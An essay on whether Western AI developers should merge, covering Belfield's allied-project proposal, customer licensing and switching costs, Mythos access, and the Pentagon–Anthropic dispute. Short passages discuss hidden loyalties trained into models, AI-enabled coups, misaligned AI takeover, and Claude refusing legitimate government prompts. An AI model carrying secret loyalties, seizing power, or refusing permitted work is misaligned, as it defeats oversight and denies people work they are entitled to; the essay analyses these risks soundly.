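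The author added that one careful developer could change how all the others work, for example by publishing strong evidence that ordinary training produces power-seeking models. The commenter doubted that a company would give its rivals a valuable alignment method. The author expected one good developer to outweigh the bad ones for a few more years, but thought this could reverse once AI can design weapons that could end the world. On that view, the case for merging gets stronger as AI becomes more capable, but a merger would also concentrate more power.

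One project is easier to pause than several because fewer people have to agree. Its researchers could investigate a warning sign, such as a model scheming against its overseers, without losing ground to a Western competitor. A government could order several companies to pause, but it would need the legal power to do so and would have to resist lobbying from all of them.

### A proposal for an allied project

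Belfield proposes a public-private partnership between the US government, its allies and the leading Western AI and chip companies. The closest precedent is the F-35 fighter jet program, in which the United States leads, a private contractor does most of the work, and allies receive access partly according to what they contribute. That program cost about $400 billion to develop and is notorious for delays and overruns. The partnership would grow in stages:

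1. The members agree on a pilot and order the next generation of AI chips in advance.
2. They build a data center, probably in the United States and under US security, and train a frontier model with thorough testing. Licensed companies in member countries might then adapt the model and sell access to it.
3. If the pilot works, they repeat the process with each new generation of chips, every one to two years.
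4. Chip companies sell their newest chips to the partnership first, and perhaps eventually to nobody else. Private developers can buy older chips, so they can still build smaller models, but not the largest ones.
5. The partnership shares evidence about its training runs with China and other adversaries, much as countries do under arms control treaties.

Belfield ranks three ways of organizing frontier AI, with 1 as the best:

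| Desired property | Private companies | One national project | US-led allied project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Secure against theft | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Safe | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Avoids harmful racing | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Unlikely to provoke conflict | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Hard to misuse | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Feasible | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The ranks are Belfield's own judgments. They also leave out the option of several companies under strict rules, which Hadshar and Davidson compare with a merger. Government security requirements, for instance, would improve the private companies' rank in the second row.

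Belfield acknowledges serious drawbacks. The plan would cut the number of frontier projects from perhaps four to perhaps one. It would be more bureaucratic than a market and could force everyone to use a single approach to pre-training. Some staff from allied countries might be spies, as Klaus Fuchs was in the Manhattan Project. Secrecy could also suppress debate, as it did during the Cold War, when it contributed to US fears of a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union. Belfield therefore wants strong oversight by Congress and the courts.

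Part of the case has weakened since 2024. Belfield expected frontier data centers to cost hundreds of billions of dollars, and governments could help pay for them. But the largest US technology companies already invest on that scale without a government partnership.

Allies also have a new reason to distrust a project under US control. Leicht (2026) recounts in *The Moonshot* how the US government shut down Claude Fable 5 over domestic cybersecurity concerns. The government used export controls because they were the strongest tool available at short notice, and cut allies off from the model as a side effect. Leicht concludes that no ally can truly rely on American frontier AI.

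Belfield expects the US government to make the main decisions in the partnership, though allies could object or leave. The allies' place in the chip supply chain would give them some leverage, but Taiwan, Japan and South Korea might not dare to use it because they rely on the United States for their defense.

### What the people in charge could do

Hadshar and Davidson object mainly to the power a single project would have. The public would depend on the project's own staff and its government overseers to expose misconduct, because there would be no rival engineers to do it. The project could also keep its best model to itself. A company that does this today may lose customers to a competitor, but a single project could sell weaker models at a high price and use the strongest one to extend its lead.

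Its leaders could also build hidden loyalties into a model by secretly training it to favor them. Such a model might behave normally for years, then give officials slightly slanted advice or follow its makers' orders in a crisis. If the armed forces and every government agency used the same model, one act of sabotage would affect all of them. With several developers, agencies could use different models and ask one company's experts to test another's. But competition can make this problem worse. Hadshar and Davidson point out that a chief executive in a fierce race might find it easier to justify skipping the internal checks that would catch a hidden loyalty.

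A single project would probably be closer to the executive branch, since the president and the rest of the government would have fewer projects to deal with. The project would gain government resources, but it and the government would become less independent of each other. Belfield ranks a purely national project as the easiest to misuse.

An article in War on the Rocks compares control of AI with control of nuclear weapons, which a US president can launch on sole authority. Polls show that most Americans are uncomfortable with that authority. The article raises the same concern about the heads of today's AI companies, whose decisions could eventually harm millions of people. Keeping several developers spreads those decisions among more people, but a handful of people would still make them.

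In the worst case, those people could use AI to seize the state, a risk that *AI-enabled coups* (2025) examines. A coup normally needs soldiers who follow orders and officials who keep the country running, and any of them can refuse or warn others. AI that could do their jobs would remove much of this protection. The danger is greatest if the plotters' AI is far better than anyone else's, as it could be with a single project. If rivals had similar models, courts, legislators and loyal military units could use them to detect and resist a coup.

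Power could also become concentrated without a coup. In an interview with the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours, Hadshar describes a future in which Americans get richer and elect whoever offers them the most, while a few oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment and shape what people believe. Several rich AI companies could bring about this future too, so having rivals is only a partial safeguard.

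### If AI takeover is the larger danger

A commenter on Forethought's note argued that its conclusion depends on a low estimate of the risk that AI takes over, because if AI escapes human control, it hardly matters which humans had the most power beforehand. Hadshar and Davidson put the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10%, and they had not modeled how that risk compares with the risk from concentrated power.

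Hadshar answered that many people have higher estimates and many have lower, but that even a much higher estimate wouldn't settle the question. A merger could worsen the race with China, making AI takeover more likely. Racing within the West might matter less, because the government can regulate it and competition sometimes improves safety.

A rough calculation helps to separate the two points. Assume that AI takeover and a permanent dictatorship are equally bad, and that merging raises the chance of dictatorship by 5 percentage points. The table gives the change in total risk from merging:

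| Takeover risk with several projects | If merging cuts takeover risk by a quarter | If merging raises takeover risk by a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | −2 + 5 = 3 points worse | 0.8 + 5 = 5.8 points worse |
| 40% | −10 + 5 = 5 points better | 4 + 5 = 9 points worse |

The commenter is right that the estimate matters, since a high enough one can reverse the conclusion, but only if merging reduces the risk of takeover. If merging increases that risk, a higher estimate strengthens the case against merging. The disagreement therefore depends heavily on how China would respond, and there is very little evidence about that.

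Hadshar also questioned whether rule by a human dictator would be better than rule by AI, since some dictatorships could be worse than extinction. Someone who disagrees would give the 5 points less weight, so merging would look better to them.

An AI-enabled coup may also make an AI takeover more likely. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* pointed out that plotters would have to trust AI to seize power for them and couldn't easily use people to control it. A misaligned AI could then take power for itself. If so, even someone who worries only about AI takeover has a reason to oppose a project that makes coups easier.

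### Could rules inside one project replace rivals?

One design tries to combine a single project with market competition. In the discussion of Forethought's note, a commenter proposed a "Pre-Training Project" that would train the base model, test it for catastrophic risks and do almost nothing else. It would be strictly banned from selling products or lobbying politicians. More than five companies would adapt the model for different uses and compete to sell it, but Western developers would not race each other to train a bigger one.

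The sellers would still depend on one supplier. The project could delay a release, favor certain companies or keep a stronger model for the government. Rules could forbid this, but someone outside the project would have to discover a violation and enforce the rules, perhaps against a president who benefited from the violation. Hadshar and Davidson had seen no plan whose safeguards were close to strong enough, and they asked what would stop a very powerful project from ignoring its safeguards.

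Technical controls could make some rules harder to break. Belfield describes chips that start a large training run only after several parties have approved it cryptographically. An allied project could give keys to several governments, so that none of them could train a new model alone. But the keys wouldn't prevent the misuse of a finished model, and people attempting a coup might not need to train a new one.

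Hadshar and Davidson also suggest keeping developers separate but requiring them to get a central body's approval before training a significantly more capable model. This could provide much of the control over risky training that supporters of a merger want. A critic in the discussion replied that rules this strict are a form of centralization. One body would indeed decide who could go ahead, and its mistakes could affect every developer. But it wouldn't own the models, and a developer that was refused approval would still have its staff and existing models.

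## How does rivalry change the terms on which customers get models?

Customers get better terms when developers' models are close in ability. Prices fall, models reach the public sooner, and a customer that one developer refuses can often go to another. Developers also have less control over how people use their models, which weakens rules meant to prevent harm. Switching developers is cheap for simple applications but can be expensive for a business that has built agents or fine-tuned a model with one developer.

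### Four kinds of customer license

Most customers pay to use a model on the developer's servers. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (Qian, Mehra and Liu, 2025) describes how a business gets a specialized model this way. The business cleans and uploads its data, and the developer fine-tunes the model on them. The business pays one fee for the fine-tuning and another for using the result, but the developer keeps the parameters. A law firm that has a model fine-tuned on its case files therefore can't take that model to another developer, though it can take the files.

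Cloud companies also resell access. The customer then contracts with Amazon, Google or Microsoft, but the developer can still limit who uses the model. According to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, a security team must pass Anthropic's own vetting to use Mythos, Anthropic's restricted model for cybersecurity and biology, even when it gets access through a cloud company.

Customers can run an open-weight model themselves or choose any company that hosts it. License conditions vary by developer. Meta excluded very large companies from its Llama license, while OpenAI attached very few conditions to its gpt-oss models. A developer can still charge for running a model whose weights are free, as Alibaba does with its Qwen models.

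Under selective access, the developer decides which customers may use the model at all.

| License | Who can restrict use | Who can change the price | Who can withdraw the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's servers | Developer | Developer | Developer |
| Cloud resale | Developer and cloud company | Developer and cloud company | Either of them |
| Open weights | Developer, through license terms that are hard to enforce | Each hosting company, for its own service | Nobody, once customers have copies |
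| Selective access | Developer, sometimes with a government | Developer | Developer |

*When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (2026) reports that developers retire closed models roughly every 12 months, and every product built on one has to switch to another model before the retirement date.

A government can also force a developer to withdraw a model, as the United States did with Fable 5. The export controls of June 12, 2026 barred Anthropic from giving foreigners access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5, even inside the United States, so the company turned both models off for everyone (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). Customers could still use older Claude models or OpenAI's GPT-5.5. But the US government also asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*).

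### Who got Mythos, and why

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. The model had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and attackers could have used the same ability. Through *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic gave the model to eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the security company CrowdStrike. More than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software got access.

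Later that month, Madhavi Singh argued in the competition-policy publication ProMarket that the project might break US antitrust law. Google could secure its browser while makers of competing browsers had to wait, and CrowdStrike had a tool that smaller security firms lacked. OpenAI, Meta and Oracle were not members, and it was unclear how Anthropic had decided which infrastructure was critical. Members also shared technical information, which could help them coordinate in other ways. Singh doubted the security rationale because OpenAI once withheld GPT-2 as too dangerous, and the large-scale harms it feared never occurred. Singh wanted the companies to ask the Justice Department to review the arrangement.

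Anthropic argues that defenders need time to repair security flaws before attackers get similar models. In June, it expected many other companies to have such models within 6 to 12 months (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). Its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by June.

The comparison with GPT-2 looks weak, because Mythos completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company in 3 of 10 attempts in a test by the UK's AI Security Institute. No earlier model had completed it. But the danger only justifies keeping the model from people who might misuse it, not giving it to a large security company months before a small, honest one. Anthropic could answer that it had to start somewhere, and that flaws in the most widely used software put the most people at risk. For most of the partners it added in June, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

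A week after the Glasswing announcement, OpenAI chose a wider program. *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) offered verification to thousands of individual defenders and rejected the idea that anyone should "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves." Wider access was easier for OpenAI to offer because the model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, was a more permissive version of one it already sold.

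Access to Mythos has widened a great deal since April:

| Date in 2026 | Who could use the models |
|---|---|
| April 7 | About 50 organizations get Mythos Preview |
| June 2 | Anthropic announces about 150 more, in over 15 countries |
| June 9 | Vetted partners get Mythos 5, and the public gets Fable 5, the same model with safeguards |
| June 12 | Nobody can use Mythos 5 or Fable 5 |
| Late June | Over 100 US companies and agencies regain Mythos 5 |
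| July 1 | Fable 5 returns worldwide |
| August 21 | Business customers can scan their code with Mythos 5, without prompting it directly |
| October 6 | Security professionals can apply for Mythos under three levels of access |

The US government also has a role in deciding who gets access to Anthropic's Mythos. In the spring the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to give access to about 70 more organizations, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic's plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. The government now helps review applications for the highest level of access, which is for teams that test systems such as power grids and interbank transfers.

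The lowest level is open to individuals who have a paid plan and can prove their identity, and Anthropic aims to decide on applications within two days. So the small firms Singh had in mind can now apply, though the original Glasswing members, who moved to the highest level, had a head start of about six months.

A newer concern is what approved security firms may sell. Anthropic requires separate approval for each service, and doesn't yet approve products that let a firm's customers prompt the model. OpenAI says its trusted access may not extend to outside customers at all. Such limits make sense for security, because a person who receives only a finished patch can't ask the model for an attack. But Anthropic also sells its own security product, which was already running on Mythos 5 in August, when *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) described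 versions from Anthropic's partners as still to come.

### Prices, releases and rules on use

Mythos became much cheaper as access widened. Mythos Preview cost $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. Mythos 5 cost $10 and $50 in June, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5 along with Providing Mythos 5*, and Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists $8 and $40. A scan that reads 2 million tokens and writes 200,000 would have cost

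2 × $25 + 0.2 × $125 = **$75**

at the first price, and costs 2 × $8 + 0.2 × $40 = **$24** now. Competition probably explains part of the drop, but the newer models may also be cheaper to run.

Competition from a rival can lower prices even for customers who never switch developers. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) cites industry reports that DeepSeek's prices have anchored those of other Chinese developers since early 2025.

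A developer that holds a model back also risks losing sales to rivals. GPT-5.5 completed the UK institute's simulated attack in 2 of 10 attempts, according to Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026). That is one fewer success than Mythos had, which is too small a difference to show which model is better. So within about a month of the Mythos announcement, customers without access to Mythos could buy a model close to it.

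Anthropic released Fable 5 a month later, on June 9, with new safeguards. On June 2 it had written that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built safeguards strong enough for a general release. On June 12 the government acted because of a technique for getting around the new safeguards. The timing is consistent with competition hurrying the release, but Anthropic may have just finished its safeguards that week, and it considered the technique too narrow to justify a recall.

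Rules on use are hard to enforce when customers have alternatives. Suppose a marketing company wants a model to write fake product reviews. If four developers refuse and a fifth accepts, the company pays the fifth and still gets its reviews. What customers can do therefore depends mostly on the least strict supplier whose model is good enough for the task. If that model is open-weight, no developer has to approve the request. Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (2026) noted that Chinese open models were beginning to show similar cybersecurity abilities, which made restrictions on American models less useful.

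The same freedom protects customers from overly broad rules. At launch, Fable 5's safeguards blocked some legitimate security work, and a researcher whose work they interrupted could try OpenAI's program instead. Refusals still have some effect if the remaining supplier is much worse, or if all the leading developers refuse the same things.

### Why developers open their models, or don't

*The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses "openness" for everything a developer publishes that makes its model easier to adapt, such as documentation, tools and weights. Openness lowers customers' costs, so customers build more and pay the developer more for hosting and other services. By August 2026, people had published more than 150,000 modified versions of Qwen models on the sharing platform Hugging Face.

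Openness also has a drawback for the developer. Published configurations and tools can later help a customer adopt a competitor's model, because the customer can reuse its data processing and tests. Supporters of open weights consider this a benefit, and in July 2026 a coalition of developers and cloud companies argued that open weights help customers avoid lock-in. A developer that wants to keep its customers may see easier switching as a reason to publish less, especially since it can't take back what it has published.

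Xu and colleagues turn this trade-off into a two-period model, which they revised in November 2026. A customer adapts an AI model and sells an application built on it. In the first period it can buy only from one developer, the incumbent, which chooses a high or low fee and a level of openness, η. In the second period a newcomer offers a competing model at the low fee. The customer stays with the incumbent, which by then charges the low fee too, if

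*kQ* ≥ η.

*Q* is how much the customer invested in adapting the incumbent's model in the first period, and *k* is how much the customer learned from each unit of use. That learning helps only with the incumbent's model, while what the incumbent published helps equally with the newcomer's.

The incumbent has three strategies worth considering:

- **Harvest:** charge the high fee, publish everything, and let the customer leave.
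- **Defend:** charge the high fee, and publish little enough to keep the customer.
- **Dominate:** charge the low fee, so that the customer uses the model more and learns more. The incumbent can then publish quite a lot and still keep it.

In one of the paper's examples, the customer earns 5 per unit of use and the fee is either 2.5 or 0.5. The formulas give these profits for the incumbent, with the best choice in bold:

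| *k* | Harvest | Defend | Dominate | Openness, as a share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | **7.8** | 6.8 | 5.1 | 100% |
| 0.21 | 7.8 | **8.1** | 7.5 | 24% |
| 0.25 | 7.8 | 8.6 | **9.0** | 86% |

The incumbent's openness falls and then rises as customer learning gets stronger. When customers learn little, keeping them would require so much secrecy that the incumbent does better by letting them leave. When they learn a lot, their experience keeps them from leaving even if the incumbent is fairly open.

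A law that required full openness could therefore backfire. At *k* = 0.25, the incumbent could no longer keep the customer, so it would raise its first-period fee from 0.5 to 2.5. Compared with what it would do without the law, the customer would invest 39% less in the first period, then switch to the newcomer and invest 9% more in the second. Xu and colleagues call this an openness trap if the early loss to society is larger than the later gain. The trap can disappear if the customer's experience is also useful with other models, because the incumbent is then less likely to keep the customer and has less reason to offer the low fee even without the law.

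The model helps explain why developers differ, but it can't identify any one company's motives. Meta published Llama's weights through 2025, then released Muse Spark in April 2026 without them. Meta may have withheld them to keep rivals from taking its customers. Muse Spark's capabilities or the risk of misuse could also explain the decision, but the model assumes that all developers' AI models are equally capable and doesn't include misuse. It also assumes that a fully open developer can keep charging its chosen fee. In practice, other companies can host an open-weight model and undercut the developer, which makes Harvest less profitable than the table suggests.

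### What it costs to switch

Chatbot users seem to switch models easily. In *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a survey of 237 fairly tech-savvy users, 82% had used at least two models in the previous six months.

For businesses, it depends on what they have built. *When the Model Retires* (2026) examined how programmers changed open-source applications when a developer withdrew the model they used. The median changes were:

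| Type of application | Files changed | Lines changed |
|---|---|---|
| Sends prompts only | 2 | 6 |
| Agent that uses tools | 5 | 63 |
| Searches a store of documents | 7 | 155 |
| Uses a fine-tuned model | 14 | 693 |

About 78% of the applications only sent prompts. The fine-tuned ones needed the most work because the old fine-tuning is useless on a new base model. The figure for agents may be too low, since the three more complex types needed 224 to 411 lines in a hand-checked sample.

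Counting lines of code also leaves out testing, which may well take longer than the edits. A prompt written for one model can work badly with another, so a team that tries a new model with its old prompt may underrate the new model. Customers have to do some of this work about once a year anyway, when the developer retires their model. That is a good time to consider a rival, because staying with the same developer also takes work.

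Long conversations create a smaller switching cost. Developers heavily discount text their servers have recently processed and stored, and a customer who switches loses that discount. *Measuring and Charging for Retained Context in Long-Context LLM Services* (2026) compared continuing a conversation on a DeepSeek model with moving it to a Qwen model. If sending a 100,000-token history to DeepSeek for the first time cost $1, continuing there would cost about 2 cents, and moving the history to Qwen would cost about 56 cents. A customer would rarely move mid-task, but would save money by starting the next task with Qwen.

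Agents can make it harder for a customer to switch developers. As tokens get cheaper, *Token Economics for LLM Agents* predicts that developers will earn more from what surrounds the model, such as stored memory, document databases and formats for calling tools. MCP, a shared standard for connecting models to tools, removes some of the work of switching, but logins and other details still differ. A company whose sales agent keeps two years of client notes on one developer's servers might replace the model quickly but struggle to move the notes.

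Closed models' large share of usage despite higher prices is weaker evidence of lock-in than it looks. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) reports that closed models handled about 80% of the tokens on OpenRouter in mid-2025, at an average price of $1.86 per million tokens, compared with $0.23 for open models. But OpenRouter's customers can switch easily, so they were probably paying for quality. Most of the platform's activity has since moved to Chinese open-weight models.

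A business can get similar flexibility by putting a routing layer between its software and several developers' models. The layer can send easy requests to a cheap model and hard ones to the best, and redirect all requests to another supplier if one fails. It can't move a fine-tuned model or stored memories, and one developer's approval to use a restricted model doesn't carry over to another developer's. Few businesses add a routing layer even when they have to change models. In *When the Model Retires*, only about one migration in 25 introduced one.

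Routing also depends on the other suppliers having spare computing capacity. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) notes that serving another client may be very costly for a developer with limited capacity. When a popular model suddenly becomes unavailable, as Fable 5 did, many customers need a replacement at the same time.

### The same licenses with a sole leader

A sole leader could offer the same kinds of license and earn much more from them. Suppose a task is worth $10 to a customer when the leader's model does it. If a weaker open-weight model costs $1 to use and produces a result worth $7, the customer gains $6 by using it, so the leader can charge at most $4. Without any substitute, the leader could charge almost $10. Older open-weight models would still limit prices for ordinary work, but not for tasks that only the leader's model can do.

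The leader could also take over its customers' businesses. *The Inference Bottleneck* (2026) studies a developer that sells access to application companies while competing with them. Suppose the leader earns $1 million a year by selling access to a legal-software company, and could earn $3 million by serving that company's clients directly. It would then gain $2 million a year by giving the company slower or worse service until the clients move to the leader. If the company can switch to an equally good model, the leader loses the $1 million and may gain nothing. Even with several developers, a customer that can't easily switch faces a similar risk.

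If only one developer led the field, choosing who could use its models would give it power over whole industries. Security companies spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026), but OpenAI soon gave them another place to apply. If Anthropic had been the only source, it could have decided for much longer which security companies had the best tools.

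It is less clear whether a sole leader would release its weights. In Xu and colleagues' model, a developer limits openness only to stop customers from leaving, so a developer without competitors would publish everything. A real leader would probably worry that other companies could host the weights more cheaply or use them to catch up.

If one developer led alone, its rules on use would be much more effective, because a customer it refused would have no comparable model to turn to. This could prevent serious misuse if the rules were good, but it would also make bad or self-serving rules harder to escape and leave customers little power to negotiate. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) already finds that some developers impose terms that customers can't negotiate and that disclaim responsibility for failures. With several developers, a customer can at least look for one that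 accepts more responsibility.

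## What changes for a government that can buy from several developers?

A government that can choose among several developers gets lower prices and can drop a supplier without giving up AI. It can also refuse a developer's conditions on how it uses a model, including conditions meant to prevent harm. In February 2026 the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, rejected Anthropic's conditions and then tried to shut the company out of far more than the department's own contracts. Two courts have since disagreed about how much of this was legal. A second supplier protects a government well against losing the first, but does little to protect it against failures they share.

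### How the US government buys AI

Most US agencies don't negotiate with developers from scratch, because the General Services Administration (GSA), the government's central purchasing office, agrees on prices and terms that other agencies can use when they place orders. The seller may be the developer, a cloud company, or a contractor whose product includes the model. A model needs a security authorization before officials put sensitive data into it, and a company that supports classified projects needs a clearance.

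Security vetting limits how many developers an agency can switch to. Anthropic's clearance for Top Secret work took 18 months of vetting, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). A rival with an equally good model but no clearance can't quickly take over work on a classified network.

The Pentagon contracted with several developers in parallel. In July 2025 its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. It also announced agreements with the same ceiling for Google, OpenAI and xAI. Because the Pentagon did not promise to spend the full amount, it could spend more with whichever developer served it best than with the others.

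Civilian agencies got their best prices through GSA's OneGov program, which negotiates for the whole government. In August 2025 Anthropic offered Claude to all three branches for $1, and Google later charged 47 cents per agency for Gemini. These prices didn't last. OpenAI switched to charging by use in September 2026, and Anthropic followed on October 27 with a 40% discount on tokens and no minimum purchase, as Wilkinson (2026) reported in *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*.

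An agency that uses $100,000 worth of tokens a month at list prices now pays $60,000. That is a 40% discount, but a steep increase for an agency that had been paying almost nothing. Competition probably explains the nearly free offers, since each developer had reason to want agencies to get used to its product before a competitor's, but it didn't guarantee that the offers would last.

Charging by use makes it easier to change suppliers, because an agency can move half its work to another developer next month without paying for Claude usage it no longer needs. It also makes costs harder to predict. Suppose 50 of an agency's 1,000 employees run AI agents, and each uses 50 times as many tokens as a colleague who uses a chatbot. Those 50 people account for 2,500 of every 3,450 tokens, or nearly three quarters of the bill, so a few more users like them could push the agency over budget.

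### Two limits on the use of Claude

US defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national security work, under a usage policy that allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. The policy prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system could select a target and launch a strike by itself.

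Both limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic couldn't see the Pentagon's prompts or enforce the limits technically, so it relied on the Pentagon to follow them.

In fall 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic began discussing Claude's use on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two prohibitions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that existing law was not written for the surveillance that AI makes possible, and that Claude was not reliable enough to kill without human control. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it disagreed.

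On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every Pentagon contract for AI services. At a meeting on February 24, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" but said the Pentagon had many other vendors, none of which had raised concerns like Anthropic's. Anthropic had until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept the language. If it refused, Hegseth would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without its usage restrictions.

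Amodei publicly refused on February 26. The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced the supply-chain designation and barred anyone doing business with the military from any commercial activity with Anthropic. Under that ban, a company that made boots for the army could no longer use Claude to do its accounts. The Pentagon allowed itself up to six months to phase Claude out.

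OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon the same day. The two had reportedly settled on a "safety layer", which Amodei dismissed as "safety theater" in an internal memo that later leaked. Anthropic was a disappointed competitor, so its opinion of OpenAI's terms is weak evidence of what those terms allow.

Hegseth signed the formal designation on March 3. It relied on a four-page memo from Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who had negotiated with Anthropic. Michael argued that the company could alter Claude during a war and had sought a role in approving operations. According to Michael's later declaration, Anthropic had proposed that the Pentagon call it in real time when it wanted an exception to one of the limits. If that is accurate, a commander might well worry about having to wait for the company's response. But on March 4, Michael emailed Amodei about new contract language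 and wrote that he thought they were "very close".

### Two courts and two laws

The Pentagon had used two different laws to exclude Anthropic, and Anthropic challenged each in a different court.

| | California district court, August 27 | D.C. Circuit, September 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252, a military procurement law | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Whose interference counts as a risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
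| Does the law require a hostile motive? | Yes | No |
| Why the Pentagon acted, according to the court | Mainly to punish public criticism | Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
| Result | Designation unlawful | Exclusion upheld, 2–1 |

The California court accepted that the Pentagon was free to choose another vendor, but found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for protected speech and had denied it a fair chance to respond first. It also found that Section 3252 let the Pentagon exclude a supplier from certain national security systems, but not order other agencies or all defense contractors to stop dealing with it. Hegseth's two threats also counted against the government, because applying the Defense Production Act would imply that Claude was essential to national security, which is hard to reconcile with calling Anthropic a saboteur.

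A month later, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, reached the opposite result under the other law in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The majority treated Anthropic's refusal as a contract dispute rather than speech. It also gave weight to Claude's past refusals of tasks for government users, and to a disagreement over whether Anthropic's terms allowed the use of Claude in a military operation already under way.

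The majority held that the 2018 law doesn't require a bad motive, so a model that might fail to do what the military needs could be a risk even if its developer means well. As Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains, the majority didn't reject the California court's view that Section 3252 does require a bad motive. The dissenting judge thought that both laws require malicious intent.

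The courts also drew different conclusions from similar facts. In 2025, Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency. The appeals court saw such refusals as evidence of risk, but the California court noted that the CDC had been using the ordinary commercial model, that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem, and that nothing suggested the agency was dissatisfied.

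The evidence of possible sabotage looks weak. Anthropic can't alter a model once the Pentagon has deployed it, and the Pentagon and cloud providers test each new version before approving it. The concern about refusals is more reasonable, because training that makes a model cautious can also make it decline a legitimate order. Testing each version on military tasks would address much of it, but no test covers every situation in a war.

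On October 13 Anthropic asked all the active judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes US companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, with the request still pending, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case, citing three major cases since 2018 in which it had reversed rulings that favored the executive branch.

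The exclusion stands for now. Anthropic won one case and lost the other, but the government needed only one valid designation. Contractors that use Claude in Pentagon work face legal risk and may have to replace it at short notice, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

### How civilian agencies got Claude back

The president's order in February covered the whole government. GSA removed Claude from USAi, its shared AI platform, the same day. The Treasury, the State Department and other agencies soon followed.

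Courts blocked only some of the bans. On March 26 the California court temporarily blocked both the president's order and Hegseth's, which let civilian agencies use Claude again. On April 8 the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the separate designation under the 2018 law. It weighed a "relatively contained" financial harm to one company against the prospect of judges managing the military's AI supply in wartime, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Under the two rulings, MeriTalk reported, Anthropic lost Pentagon contracts but could still work for the rest of the government. Defense contractors could use Claude in their work for other customers.

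The August ruling then found that most of the civilian agencies in the lawsuit acted unlawfully when they cut off Claude on the president's orders. The September ruling upheld only the Pentagon's exclusion. GSA was therefore free to negotiate the new discount when Anthropic's $1 offer was about to end in October. The Department of Health and Human Services, which had moved to disable Claude after the president's order, has since given Anthropic a sole-source contract, which is awarded without competing bids. Wilkinson says the company's relations with officials outside the Pentagon appear solid.

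The government has therefore been both excluding Anthropic and buying from it. The split has been awkward for the Pentagon, which includes the National Security Agency (NSA). The NSA began using Anthropic's restricted Mythos model in the spring, and in June parts of the agency lost access to Mythos 5 because of the dispute, according to a Nextgov headline. Other developers could replace Claude for many purposes, but apparently not for everything the NSA wanted to do.

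### Replacing a supplier or punishing it

A government with several suppliers doesn't need to coerce any of them. The Pentagon could have let Anthropic's agreement lapse, accepted its help with the transition and given the work to Google, OpenAI or xAI. The Pentagon would then have had a supplier that didn't impose Anthropic's two limits, and Anthropic would have kept them, without either side having to persuade the other about autonomous weapons.

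Ending the contract would have been enough to replace Anthropic as a supplier, but Hegseth went much further. Cutting off the company's private business was a way to make it submit, or to warn others. The Pentagon agreement was worth at most $200 million over two years, or $100 million a year. Anthropic estimated that the full set of restrictions could reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, mostly because defense contractors and other customers would leave. More than 100 business customers contacted the company in alarm.

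Because Anthropic had rivals, the Pentagon may even have been more tempted to punish it. If the military couldn't have replaced Claude, pushing Anthropic toward ruin would have hurt the military too. But OpenAI was ready to sign the same day, so the Pentagon could expect most of the harm to fall on Anthropic.

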